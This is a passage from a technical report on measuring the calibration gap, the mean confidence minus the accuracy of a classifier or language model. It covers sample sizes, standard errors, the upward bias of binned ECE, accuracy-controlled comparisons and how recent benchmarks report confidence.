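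The gap is still easier to bring to zero than ECE, and the adjustment is harder to notice. Bringing ECE to zero requires either correct confidences at every level or a constant confidence, which shows up as an AUROC of 0.5. A temperature that brings the gap to zero leaves the confidences varied. With two possible answers, it also preserves their order, so AUROC doesn't change.

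## How many labelled examples does it take to measure the gap?

For a classifier that is right 75% of the time, measuring the gap to within 0.05 takes roughly 300 labelled examples, and measuring it to within 0.01 takes roughly 7,500. The strongest statistical argument for using the gap is that calibration error takes more examples to measure, and the usual estimate of it is too high on small samples.

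### The standard error

Each labelled case gives one difference, d = confidence − correctness, and the gap in a sample is the average of these differences. If the cases are drawn at random from a population, this average is an unbiased estimate of the population's gap at any sample size, and calculating it doesn't require choosing bins.

Its precision follows from the ordinary formula for the standard error of a mean, √(variance / n), which Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends for language-model test scores. The variance of d is the mean of d² minus the square of the mean of d. The mean of d² is the Brier score and the mean of d is the gap, so

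standard error = √[(Brier score − gap²) / n]

95% interval = gap ± 1.96 × standard error

The modified worked example, in which overconfidence at 0.9 cancels underconfidence at 0.6, has a gap of 0 and a Brier score of 0.195, so the standard deviation of d is √0.195, or about 0.44.

| Labels | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.044 | ±0.087 |
| 300 | 0.025 | ±0.050 |
| 1,000 | 0.014 | ±0.027 |
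| 7,500 | 0.005 | ±0.010 |

Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many labels, so estimates of the gap for small subgroups are very rough. Laya, the small model for business decisions, had a gap of −0.117 on 25 yes-or-no questions. With a standard deviation of 0.44, the interval is about ±0.17, so even the sign is uncertain.

The gap is about as hard to measure as accuracy. In this example, the variance of correctness is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. For a calibrated classifier, the variance of d is the variance of correctness minus the variance of confidence, so the gap is at least as easy to measure as accuracy. More accurate classifiers usually need fewer labels. If a classifier always answers with confidence 0.97 and is right 97% of the time, about 1,100 labels give an interval of ±0.01.

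Miller recommends comparing two classifiers on the same cases by subtracting their scores case by case and calculating the standard error of the differences. The same method works for d. If the two sets of d values have equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, pairing them halves the variance of the estimated difference between the gaps.

The factor of 1.96 comes from a normal approximation, which *Position* (2025) advises against using for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. Suppose a classifier gives 50 answers at confidence 0.95 and all are right. Every d is −0.05, so the formula gives a standard error of zero and a zero-width interval at −0.05. Yet a calibrated classifier would get all 50 right about 8% of the time.

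### The absolute gap near zero

The estimated signed gap is unbiased, but taking its absolute value biases it upward. If the true gap is zero, the estimate is positive in some samples and negative in others. These errors average to zero, but their absolute values average about 0.8 standard errors. In the modified example, where the true gap is zero, that average is 0.035 with 100 labels and 0.011 with 1,000. The bias is negligible once the true gap is several standard errors from zero.

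No formula can remove this bias completely. Berta and colleagues consider a classifier that gives every answer a confidence of 1/2 and has an unknown accuracy θ, so its absolute gap is |θ − 1/2|. The expected value of any estimate from n labels is a polynomial in θ of degree at most n. Because |θ − 1/2| has a sharp corner at 1/2 and polynomials have no corners, no estimate can have the right expected value for every θ. It is better to report the signed gap with its interval.

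### Showing that the gap is small

Suppose 100 labelled examples give a gap of 0.05, with a standard deviation of 0.44 across examples. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.04 to 0.14, so a standard significance test would reject neither a gap of zero nor a gap of 0.10. The test would detect a true gap of 0.05 only about one time in five, so failing to reject zero is weak evidence that the gap is zero.

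With a very large sample, the test can reject a gap of zero even when the true gap is too small to matter. A million labels, for example, give an interval of about ±0.001. Valentin (2026), in *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications*, calls this the "large-N problem" and recommends building a tolerance for small errors into the test. The paper covers forecasts of quantities such as temperature, but the same reasoning applies to the gap.

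An equivalence test requires positive evidence that the gap is small. The analyst chooses a margin in advance, say 0.05, and the null hypothesis is that the gap is at least that far from zero. The test rejects this hypothesis at the 5% level if the whole 90% interval, gap ± 1.645 standard errors, lies between −0.05 and 0.05. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the test checks each limit separately at the 5% level. *Calibration Bands for Mean Estimates within the Exponential Dispersion Family* (2025) describes a test that likewise requires positive evidence of calibration.

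With the modified example's standard deviation and 100 labels, 1.645 standard errors is 0.073, which is more than the 0.05 margin, so no result could pass. With 1,000 labels, a classifier passes if its observed gap is within 0.027 of zero, which happens about 95% of the time when the true gap is zero. In that case, about 670 labels are enough for an 80% chance of passing, and a margin of 0.01 raises that to about 16,700. Someone worried only about overconfidence can test just the upper limit, which takes about 480 labels for a margin of 0.05. Passing shows only that the overall gap is small. The modified example would usually pass with 1,000 labels even though its ECE is 0.10.

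### Related questions

All of these numbers assume independent cases. Many tests include several questions about one passage, or the same question in several languages. If a model misreads the passage, it may give wrong answers with high confidence to every question about it, so ten such questions provide less information than ten unrelated ones.

Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which add up the deviations within each group before squaring them:

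clustered standard error = (1/n) √[Σ over groups (Σ within the group (d − gap))²]

Miller calculated both kinds of standard error for the scores of Anthropic models on three tests. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered error was 3.05 times the ordinary one, so the test was as informative as about 1,000 independent questions. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which repeats 250 mathematics questions in ten languages, and 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test. These ratios are for test scores and could differ for the gap.

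According to a survey-sampling rule quoted in *GYROval* (2026), grouping questions multiplies the variance by 1 + ρ(m − 1), where m is the average number of questions per group and ρ is the correlation between questions in the same group. With ten questions per passage and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 2.8, so 1,000 questions give about the same precision as 360 independent ones. Clustered standard errors tend to be too small with fewer than about 50 groups, according to the same paper. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, estimates the uncertainty by resampling whole groups instead of single questions.

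Asking a model the same question repeatedly does not add independent cases either, so the analyst should average d within each question first. In Miller's example, where the probability of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, using four answers per question halves the variance of the average score compared with one answer, and no number of repeats can reduce it by more than two thirds.

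### Why binned ECE is too high on small samples

Suppose a perfectly calibrated classifier gives 100 answers, ten at each confidence level from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, with one bin per level. At 0.80, eight of the ten answers should be right, but the number will often be seven or nine, and either result adds 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 to ECE. These chance errors add up across bins because ECE ignores their sign, while in the gap errors of opposite sign cancel.

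| Answers | True ECE | Average measured ECE | Average measured gap | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0.104 | 0 | 0.042 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.033 | 0 | 0.013 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 0.010 | 0 | 0.004 |

With 100 answers, this calibrated classifier's measured ECE is therefore about equal to the modified example's true ECE. The bias grows roughly with the square root of the number of bins, so ECE with ten equally full bins has about three times the bias of the absolute gap, which is ECE with one bin. Using fewer bins reduces the noise but lets more real errors cancel. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues, 2019) describes this trade-off.

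One remedy is to compare the measured ECE with the ECE that chance alone would produce in a perfectly calibrated classifier. *Evaluating model calibration in classification* (2019) simulates this by keeping the confidences, repeatedly drawing new right-or-wrong outcomes as if each confidence were the true probability of being right, and recalculating ECE each time. The p-value is the share of simulated ECEs at least as high as the measured one. A classifier with a lower measured ECE than another can still have stronger evidence of miscalibration, if chance alone would give it an even lower ECE.

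Berta and colleagues' estimator, V-ECE, uses a second model to estimate whether each prediction is too high or too low. That model is trained on four fifths of the cases and applied only to the remaining fifth, rotating through all five parts. Because of this split, V-ECE cannot be too high on average before the final step, which replaces negative results with zero.

They tested it on the predictions of 176 real two-class classifiers, with simulated outcomes so that the true calibration error was known. ECE with 15 equal-width bins was too high in 88% of the tests, with a median of 1.33 times the true value. V-ECE was too high in 27%, with a median of 0.84 times the true value. But binned ECE was better at ranking two-class classifiers, because a bias they all share doesn't change their order.

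Wang (2026), in *The Verification Tax*, argues that some of the difficulty of estimating ECE is unavoidable. If accuracy can vary with confidence in any reasonably smooth way, the worst-case error of even the best ECE estimate shrinks only with about the cube root of the number of labels. Halving that error takes about eight times as many labels, compared with four times for the gap. For MMLU, a test with 14,042 questions, Wang puts the limit on the error at about 0.028 for ECE and 0.006 for accuracy. The comparison is rough because Wang sets an unknown constant in the theorem to 1 to get the ECE figure. If answers are chosen for labelling by their confidence, halving the ECE error also takes only four times as many labels. With 2,000 labels chosen this way, the ECE estimates for three language models were off by about 0.01 or less.

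### The cumulative-difference graph

A graph can show both the gap and the errors that cancel in it, without any bins. Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues (2022), in *Metrics of Calibration for Probabilistic Predictions*, construct it in three steps:

1. Sort the answers from the lowest confidence to the highest, with ties in random order.
2. After each answer, add up d for all the answers so far and divide by the total number of answers, n.
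3. Plot this running total against the share of answers covered.

They subtract confidence from correctness, so their graph is upside down compared with the one here. With d as defined above, the line rises where the classifier is overconfident and falls where it is underconfident, and its slope is the size of the error. It ends at the overall gap. For the two worked examples, the line without chance fluctuations passes through these points:

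| Right answers at 0.6 | After the 500 answers at 0.6 | After all 1,000 answers | Highest minus lowest point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 350 | −0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |

In the second row, the line falls to −0.05, which shows the errors that cancel, and climbs back to zero, which is the gap. The difference between the line's highest and lowest points, counting the starting point at zero, is the largest absolute total over any interval of confidence, so it is the sample version of the cutoff calibration error.

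Chance also makes the line wander. For a calibrated classifier, the standard deviation of the end point is

σ = √[Σ c(1 − c)] / n

and the expected range in large samples is about 1.6σ. A range above 2.5σ occurs by chance only about 5% of the time. With 1,000 labels, σ in the modified example is 0.013, so a range of 0.05 is 3.9σ and clear evidence of miscalibration. With 100 labels it is only 1.2σ, less than chance alone would produce on average.

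Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues applied the graph to a ResNet-18 image classifier on the 1.28 million ImageNet training images. The line was flat for the third of answers with confidence of at least 0.97, so the classifier was well calibrated there. For single classes, which have about 1,300 images each, binned errors changed greatly with the number of bins. The graph doesn't use bins, but its range can be small even though the classifier is miscalibrated, if overconfidence and underconfidence alternate across many neighbouring confidence levels.

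### Guarantees for any distribution

Afrin and Shihab need at least 1,266 labels per domain for a radius of 0.05, in their test for rejecting corrections to language-model judges. That is over four times the 300 labels calculated for the gap in the modified example, and the radius applies to each average separately, not to the gap. Their formula is

radius = √[ln(4(K + 1) / δ) / (2n)]

where K = 6 is the number of corrections under test and δ = 0.05 is the allowed chance that any of the limits fails. The requirement grows in stages:

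| Requirement | Labels for ±0.05 |
|---|---|
| Normal approximation, gap in the modified example | 300 |
| Normal approximation, one accuracy with the largest possible variance | 385 |
| Hoeffding's inequality, one average | 738 |
| Hoeffding's inequality, 14 averages at once | 1,266 |
| The same, for the difference between two of those averages | 5,063 |

Hoeffding's inequality holds at every sample size and assumes only independent values between 0 and 1. Its limits do not narrow when the variance is small, and they are wider than those from the normal approximation even when the variance is as large as possible. The 14 averages are the accuracy and six mean corrected scores in each of two domains. The last row is higher because it adds separate limits for mean score and accuracy, without accounting for the fact that both come from the same cases. The standard error of d accounts for this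 pairing.

Afrin and Shihab's test combines several of these averages and subtracts six radii in total. With 1,024 labels per domain, this lowers the estimated calibration error by 0.33, which explains why the test rejected so few harmful corrections.

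## Should the gap be used as a single reliability score?

The gap should not be used as a single reliability score, because a small gap doesn't show that a classifier is reliable, or that it is more reliable than one with a larger gap. The gap is still worth reporting next to other measures, and for a few purposes it is the right measure.

### The case for a single number

The argument for using the gap alone has four premises:

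1. It is easy to read.
2. It shows the direction of the error.
3. It is cheap to estimate.
4. Calibration error can't be smaller than its absolute value.

All four are true, but each supports less than it seems to.

A gap of 0.10 means ten more errors per hundred answers than the confidences imply, which readers can understand without knowing what a bin is. Sometimes the gap is also the only measure possible. In *Fooling the Mind Twice* (2026), people tried to spot deepfakes and then gave one overall confidence rating from 0% to 100%. One rating per person is enough to calculate a gap, but not ECE or AUROC.

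Readers mistake a gap of zero for good calibration. A chart caption by ffrench-Constant and colleagues describes zero as "perfectly calibrated". The name is also confusing, because *TCMQA* (2026), a test of knowledge of traditional Chinese medicine, reports a "confidence gap" that is the mean confidence in right answers minus the mean confidence in wrong ones, so a larger gap is better. Clear labels can prevent confusion over the name, but they do less to prevent the mistake about zero, since any score whose best value is zero is easy to misread this way.

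The sign of the gap matters because overconfidence and underconfidence have different consequences. Sumler and colleagues give the example of a program that decides whether a plane can land safely, where overconfidence in the wrong answer could be fatal. The consequences are milder for Laya, the small model for business decisions. Nandakishore measured a gap of −0.214, which means Laya was underconfident on average, although its documentation reads like a warning about overconfidence. A company using it would send too many cases to people, which costs money but doesn't hide errors.

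However, the sign of the gap can be wrong for most cases. In the other evaluation of Laya, the pooled gap was positive, which indicates overconfidence, but most questions were of a type on which the model was underconfident. Seligmann and colleagues argue that this cancellation between overconfidence and underconfidence is "typically not an issue in practice", which is a fair defence for badly calibrated models. But errors cancel more as calibration improves, so the sign is least informative for well-calibrated models, the ones people would most want a score to rank.

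Estimating the gap takes about as many labels as estimating accuracy, and estimating ECE takes more. In *Hierarchies of Calibration*, Resin, Yang and Gneiting (2026) describe this as a general trade-off in which stronger kinds of calibration are harder to check, while weaker ones can make forecasts look calibrated when they are far from it. With only 100 labels, a rough estimate of the gap is better than a very noisy estimate of ECE, but the gap still doesn't measure calibration.

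The gap is a lower bound on calibration error, so it can show that the error is large but not that it is small. Afrin and Shihab therefore use the bound to reject corrections, never to approve them. Many useful screening tests have the same limit, so the gap can still serve as a warning sign. A ranking, however, would reward small gaps, which can occur even when calibration error is large.

### Does a smaller gap mean a better model?

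*UniJev* (Wang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) compares about 40 models that choose among supplied answers. It reports both accuracy and mean confidence, so we can calculate the gap. Below are the results for four of the models on 764 text questions, sorted by absolute gap. The Brier score covers the probabilities of all the options. Lower is better for both the Brier score and log loss.

| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Gap | ECE | Log loss | Brier score |
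|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laya Typed-Decisions | 62.0% | 0.624 | 0.004 | 0.063 | 0.851 | 0.465 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 84.7% | 0.842 | −0.005 | 0.028 | 0.469 | 0.233 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 66.1% | 0.673 | 0.012 | 0.105 | 0.864 | 0.484 |
| JEV | 85.9% | 0.903 | 0.044 | 0.045 | 0.703 | 0.197 |

JEV ranks last by the gap, although it has the highest accuracy and the best Brier score. Qwen3.5-2B has a much smaller gap but the worst ECE in the table. With 764 questions, the standard error of the gap is up to about 0.017, so the first three gaps are indistinguishable from zero and from each other.

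Laya's result also shows how much the gap depends on the test. What appears to be the same model had a gap of −0.214 in Nandakishore's evaluation and 0.004 here, though the settings may have differed. Matta, Naphade and Zou argue in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* that calibration in general depends on which questions the evaluator chooses.

The gap can mislead even when two models are almost equally accurate. On 502 video questions, OneJev was right 73.5% of the time with a mean confidence of 0.735, a gap of zero. Qwen3.5-9B was right 73.3% of the time with a gap of 0.015, yet it had a lower ECE (0.031 against 0.061), log loss and Brier score. With so few questions, chance could explain some of the difference in ECE and all of the difference in the gap.

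Another problem is that two models' gaps can differ only because their accuracies do. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two hypothetical language models that give every answer a confidence of 1.0. If one is right 90% of the time and the other 60%, their gaps are 0.10 and 0.40.

The same thing happens with less extreme models. Let a be a model's accuracy, μ₁ its mean confidence in right answers and μ₀ its mean confidence in wrong ones. Then

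gap = a·μ₁ + (1 − a)·μ₀ − a = μ₀ − a·(1 − μ₁ + μ₀)

Suppose several models all have a mean confidence of 0.9 when they are right (μ₁) and 0.7 when they are wrong (μ₀), and differ only in how often they are right. The gap is 0.30 at an accuracy of 50%, 0.10 at 75%, zero at 87.5% and −0.06 at 95%. The model with accuracy closest to 87.5% therefore has the smallest absolute gap. These figures come from a formula that Yang and colleagues derive for ECE. The formula always holds for the gap, but it holds for ECE only if the models are overconfident in every bin.

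It isn't obviously a flaw that the gap depends on accuracy. Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy, and a model that is right 60% of the time shouldn't give every answer a confidence of 1.0. Its users are worse off than those of a more accurate model that is equally confident. So the raw gap should include accuracy when it is used to measure how far a model's confidences will mislead someone who takes them at face value. But researchers often conclude from such scores that larger models, or models that reason at length before answering, are better at recognising their own mistakes. A smaller gap is no evidence of this if it comes only from making fewer mistakes.

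Yang and colleagues tested for the effect in eight pairs of open models on five sets of questions. Three pairs compared a large model with a small one, and five compared more reasoning with less. Across the 40 combinations, the difference in accuracy correlated at −0.670 with the difference in raw ECE (95% interval −0.81 to −0.45), so the more accurate model of a pair tended to have the lower ECE. The interval is probably too narrow, because the 40 points share models and questions. The correlation alone also doesn't establish the cause, since it would appear too if stronger models really were better calibrated.

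### Three ways to hold accuracy constant

To separate the two explanations, Yang and colleagues propose three controlled comparisons.

Instance alignment keeps only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong, so the models have the same accuracy on the same questions. It kept a median of 78% of the questions and never fewer than 55%.

Distribution alignment keeps every question but changes the weights. If the stronger model has accuracy a_A and the weaker one a_B, the stronger model's answers get these weights:

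weight of a right answer = a_B / a_A

weight of a wrong answer = (1 − a_B) / (1 − a_A)

The stronger model's weighted accuracy is then a_B, and the analyst recalculates ECE or the Brier score with the weights.

Candidate alignment pools both models' answers to each question, and each model then assigns every pooled answer a probability of being correct. The two models' probabilities for an answer therefore refer to the same fixed event, that the answer is correct. The method also shows whether a model favours its own answers.

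Yang and colleagues call it a ranking reversal when the model with the better raw score has the worse score after alignment. They obtained confidence in three ways: a stated percentage, the probability of answering "True" when asked to check an answer, and the share of ten repeated runs that agreed with the first. That gave 120 comparisons. The model with the lower raw ECE stayed ahead under all three alignments in only 28.3% of the comparisons and fell behind under all three in 10.0%. Reversals were much rarer when the two accuracies differed by less than ten points. Most reversals don't look like noise, because a typical one reappeared about 92% of the time when Yang and colleagues resampled the questions.

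### What reweighting does to a calibrated model

Reversals are evidence against the raw ranking only if the aligned score is fair to good models, and distribution alignment can be unfair to them. A perfectly calibrated model that gives 500 answers at confidence 0.9 and 500 at 0.6 has an accuracy of 75%. To compare it with a model that is right 50% of the time, we weight each right answer by 0.50 / 0.75 = 2/3 and each wrong answer by 0.50 / 0.25 = 2.

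| Confidence | Right | Wrong | Share right | Right, weighted | Wrong, weighted | Share right, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 450 | 50 | 90% | 300 | 100 | 75% |
| 0.6 | 300 | 200 | 60% | 200 | 400 | 33% |

The answers at 0.9 are now right only 75% of the time. Both the gap and ECE have risen from 0 to 0.22, although the model's confidences were correct at both levels. The weights divide the odds of a right answer by three at every level, so a calibrated model can pass this test only if all its confidences are 0 or 1.

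Suppose the weaker model gives every answer a confidence of 0.5. It is also calibrated, but its confidences don't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Both models have an ECE of zero before reweighting, but reweighting the informative model down to 50% accuracy puts the uninformative one ahead. The Brier score, where lower is better, also reverses. The informative model scores 0.165 against 0.25 before reweighting, and 0.26 against 0.25 after. The Brier ranking depends on which target accuracy the analyst chooses, since reweighting the weaker model up to 75% instead leaves the informative model ahead, still with 0.165 against 0.25.

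Yang and colleagues state the assumption that would justify the weights, which is that a model's confidences in its right answers, and in its wrong ones, stay comparable when its accuracy changes. If that held, the model in the example would be overconfident at an accuracy of 50%. But a good model is less confident on harder questions, including the ones it gets right. On the LifeEval questions about age at death, average confidence fell by 0.56 points for every point of accuracy lost as the questions got harder. For the assumption to hold there, average confidence would have to be 56 points higher in right answers than in wrong ones, which is a very large difference.

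Instance alignment has a weaker form of this problem, because it also selects answers by whether they were right. If the other model is right on a random 60% of the questions, the answers it keeps at 0.9 confidence are right 93% of the time. It does allow one clean comparison, on questions that both models got wrong, where a difference in mean confidence can't come from accuracy or from the choice of questions.

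Candidate alignment avoids the problem because nobody selects or weights the answers by their correctness. A model that gives every answer its true probability stays calibrated on any such pool. But the test covers judging answers rather than producing them. Yang and colleagues recommend distribution alignment as the default and candidate alignment only as a diagnostic, though the example suggests more caution about that default.

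A reversal therefore shows that the raw ranking depends on the mix of right and wrong answers. It doesn't show that that ranking was wrong, or which model to use. Yang and colleagues leave open whether their aligned rankings predict anything useful, such as which model is safer to use with a confidence threshold.

### Four classifiers with the same accuracy

The alternatives to the gap are easiest to compare when every classifier has the same accuracy. The four invented classifiers below each answer 1,000 two-option questions and get 800 right.

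| Classifier | More confident answers | Less confident answers |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1,000 at 0.80, 80% right | none |
| Cancelling | 500 at 0.95, 88% right | 500 at 0.65, 72% right |
| Cautious | 500 at 0.85, 96% right | 500 at 0.60, 64% right |
| Bold | 600 at 0.9999, 96% right | 400 at 0.60, 56% right |

In the next table, coverage is the largest share of answers a company could accept, starting with the most confident, while keeping errors among them to 5% or less.

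| Classifier | Gap | ECE | Brier score | Log loss | AUROC | Coverage at 5% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 0.160 | 0.500 | 0.50 | 0% |
| Cancelling | 0 | 0.070 | 0.159 | 0.504 | 0.63 | 0% |
| Cautious | −0.075 | 0.075 | 0.141 | 0.444 | 0.75 | 50% |
| Bold | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.123 | 0.497 | 0.80 | 60% |

The gap ranks Constant and Cancelling joint first, although they are the two classifiers whose answers the company could never accept automatically. ECE separates them but still ranks Constant first. The Brier score and AUROC rank Bold first, and log loss ranks Cautious first.

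Log loss and the Brier score rank the classifiers differently because Bold made 24 mistakes at a confidence of 0.9999. Each of them adds about 9.2 to the total log loss, while no mistake can add more than 1 to the total Brier score here. JEV also has a better Brier score than Qwen3.8-27B but a much worse log loss, probably because it made some of its mistakes at a confidence close to 1. Which score is preferable depends on how much harm such high-confidence mistakes do.

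Recalibration can remove the loss from miscalibration but not the loss from missing information, as Charpentier and Fernandes Machado prove for any proper score. The gap measures only miscalibration, which is often easy to fix. If we replace every confidence in the table with the share of answers that were right, Bold's log loss drops to 0.375 and Cautious's to 0.411, so Bold now leads on log loss too. Constant stays at 0.500.

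Separate gaps for each confidence level or group are more useful for finding faults than for ranking classifiers. The Cancelling classifier has a gap of 0.07 at confidence 0.95 and −0.07 at 0.65, and these cancel to give an overall gap of zero. The drawback of separate gaps is that they give several numbers instead of one, each based on fewer cases.

When computed from confidence and correctness alone, none of these measures can show that a classifier is picking a class other than the most likely one. Resin and colleagues give an example with three classes, where the forecast is always 40%, 30% and 30% but the true rates are 40%, 50% and 10%. The classifier always picks the first class with a confidence of 0.4 and is right 40% of the time, so its gap and ECE are both zero. Always picking the second class would have been right half the time. The fixed-class gaps do show the problem, at −0.2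 for the second class and 0.2 for the third. They suggest checking three things together: confidence against accuracy, the average forecast for each class, and whether the predicted class is the most common one among the cases where the classifier chose it.

### Which measure suits which use?

The gap is the right measure for forecasting how many errors a large batch will contain, provided it comes from the same population as the batch. ECE does not improve this forecast. If some errors are more serious than others, the analyst should compute the gap separately for high-stakes and low-stakes cases.

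Monitoring a classifier over time requires tracking both accuracy and mean confidence. If both fall from 80% to 60%, the gap stays at zero while the number of errors doubles. The gap is more informative when accuracy hardly changes. Wang and colleagues further trained a small model with five reward-based methods, which changed its accuracy by at most 1.4 percentage points on any type of question. For one of these methods, the gap alone describes the damage to calibration on video questions. The model answered 74.1% of them correctly with a mean confidence of 0.914, a gap of 0.173. This equals its ECE, which had been 0.077 before the extra training.

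Anyone who accepts answers above a confidence threshold needs to know the error rate above that threshold. *DecisionPivot* (Zhuang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) tested two models with nearly equal accuracy, Kev 27B (70.6%) and JEV-27B (70.3%, not the commercial JEV). Kev gave 34.1% of its answers with a confidence of 0.90 or more, and 93.8% of those were right. JEV-27B gave 47.4% of its answers at that level, and 88.9% were right. Over 7,800 questions, that is roughly 165 accepted errors for Kev and 410 for JEV-27B. But when thresholds are set by model and type of task to keep errors at 5%, the two models cover almost the same share of answers, 35.2% and 34.8%. They separate right answers from wrong ones about equally well, and only the scale of their confidences differs. Kev is therefore the better choice for a company with a fixed threshold, but has little advantage for one that can tune its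 thresholds.

Laya's results show that a small pooled gap says little about how well a threshold will work. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* looked for a confidence cut-off that would keep errors among accepted answers near 10%. With Laya's original confidences, a single cut-off accepted only 6.9% of the answers, and 13.0% of those were wrong. After the confidences were rescaled with a separate temperature for each question type, a single cut-off accepted 46.3%, with 10.5% wrong. Keeping the original confidences and using a different cut-off for each type worked almost as well, with 45.4% accepted and 10.3% wrong. The gaps by type indicated that the question types needed separate treatment, but the pooled gap of 0.027 did not.

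For choosing between models, accuracy and a proper score over all the options are a better start than the gap. After that, the choice depends on how the confidences will be used. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) compared more than ten methods of estimating confidence and found that none was best at everything. Text-based methods had the highest AUROC, 0.672, and methods that used the structure of the model's reasoning had the lowest ECE, 0.148. AUROC should matter more to someone who can recalibrate the confidences and set a threshold, and calibration to someone who has to show users the raw percentages.

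### How current evaluations report confidence

Recent evaluations rarely rely on the gap alone. ffrench-Constant and colleagues define the gap in ConfidenceBench, but they rank their 15 language models by Brier score, also list ECE, and use the gap to compare types of question.

| | Brier score | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 | 76.0% | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 | 82.7% | 0.086 |
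| Human tester | 0.105 | 70.5% | 0.053 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 0.117 | 76.6% | 0.067 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 | 55.3% | 0.344 |

They call Claude Opus 4.6 the best-calibrated model and cite its lead over the more accurate Gemini as evidence that calibration and accuracy are different. The two do differ, but this is weak evidence because the models' Brier scores are equal to three decimals and vary by about 0.01 from run to run. The Brier score also measures more than calibration. The human tester, for example, had the best ECE but only the third-best Brier score.

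The benchmark's baseline can also make a better model look worse than random guessing. Guessing among four options at a stated 25% gives a Brier score of 0.1875, and ffrench-Constant and colleagues note that five models did worse. But a model that is right half the time and always states 50% would also do worse, scoring 0.25, even though it is perfectly calibrated and twice as accurate as guessing. This happens because the score uses only the probability of the chosen answer. The Brier score over all four options, with the remaining probability spread evenly, ranks the two correctly, giving that model 0.67 and random guessing 0.75.

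*An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) reports ECE, the Brier score and the gap together, so a reader can work out how much overconfidence and underconfidence cancelled out. None of the seven measures that Zhuang and colleagues recommend is signed, so a reader can see that a model is miscalibrated but not in which direction.

The word "calibration" also needs checking, because papers use it in different senses. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) uses it to mean how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, which this report calls discrimination. It is equally easy to mistake good calibration for good discrimination. *A Calibration Benchmark for LLM Beliefs Across a Taxonomic Hierarchy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, found that ECE alone ranked GPT-4o as the best-calibrated model because its nearly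 constant confidence happened to match its nearly constant accuracy.

A useful report would give accuracy and mean confidence, so that readers can calculate the gap. It would also give ECE and its bins, a proper score over all the options, and AUROC or coverage at a stated error rate. Gaps for groups that matter to the user are worth adding if each group has enough cases.

The report should also explain how it counts refusals and failed answers, because this can change the gap. ffrench-Constant and colleagues treat a refusal as a random guess at 25% confidence, which adds nothing to the sum of errors on average. Zhuang and colleagues count a missing answer as wrong and spread its probability evenly over the options, so each missing answer adds 0.5 to the sum when there are two options. If a model fails to answer a fifth of the questions and is calibrated on the rest, its expected gap is zero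 when the evaluator treats failures as calibrated guesses, and 0.10 under Zhuang and colleagues' rule with two options.
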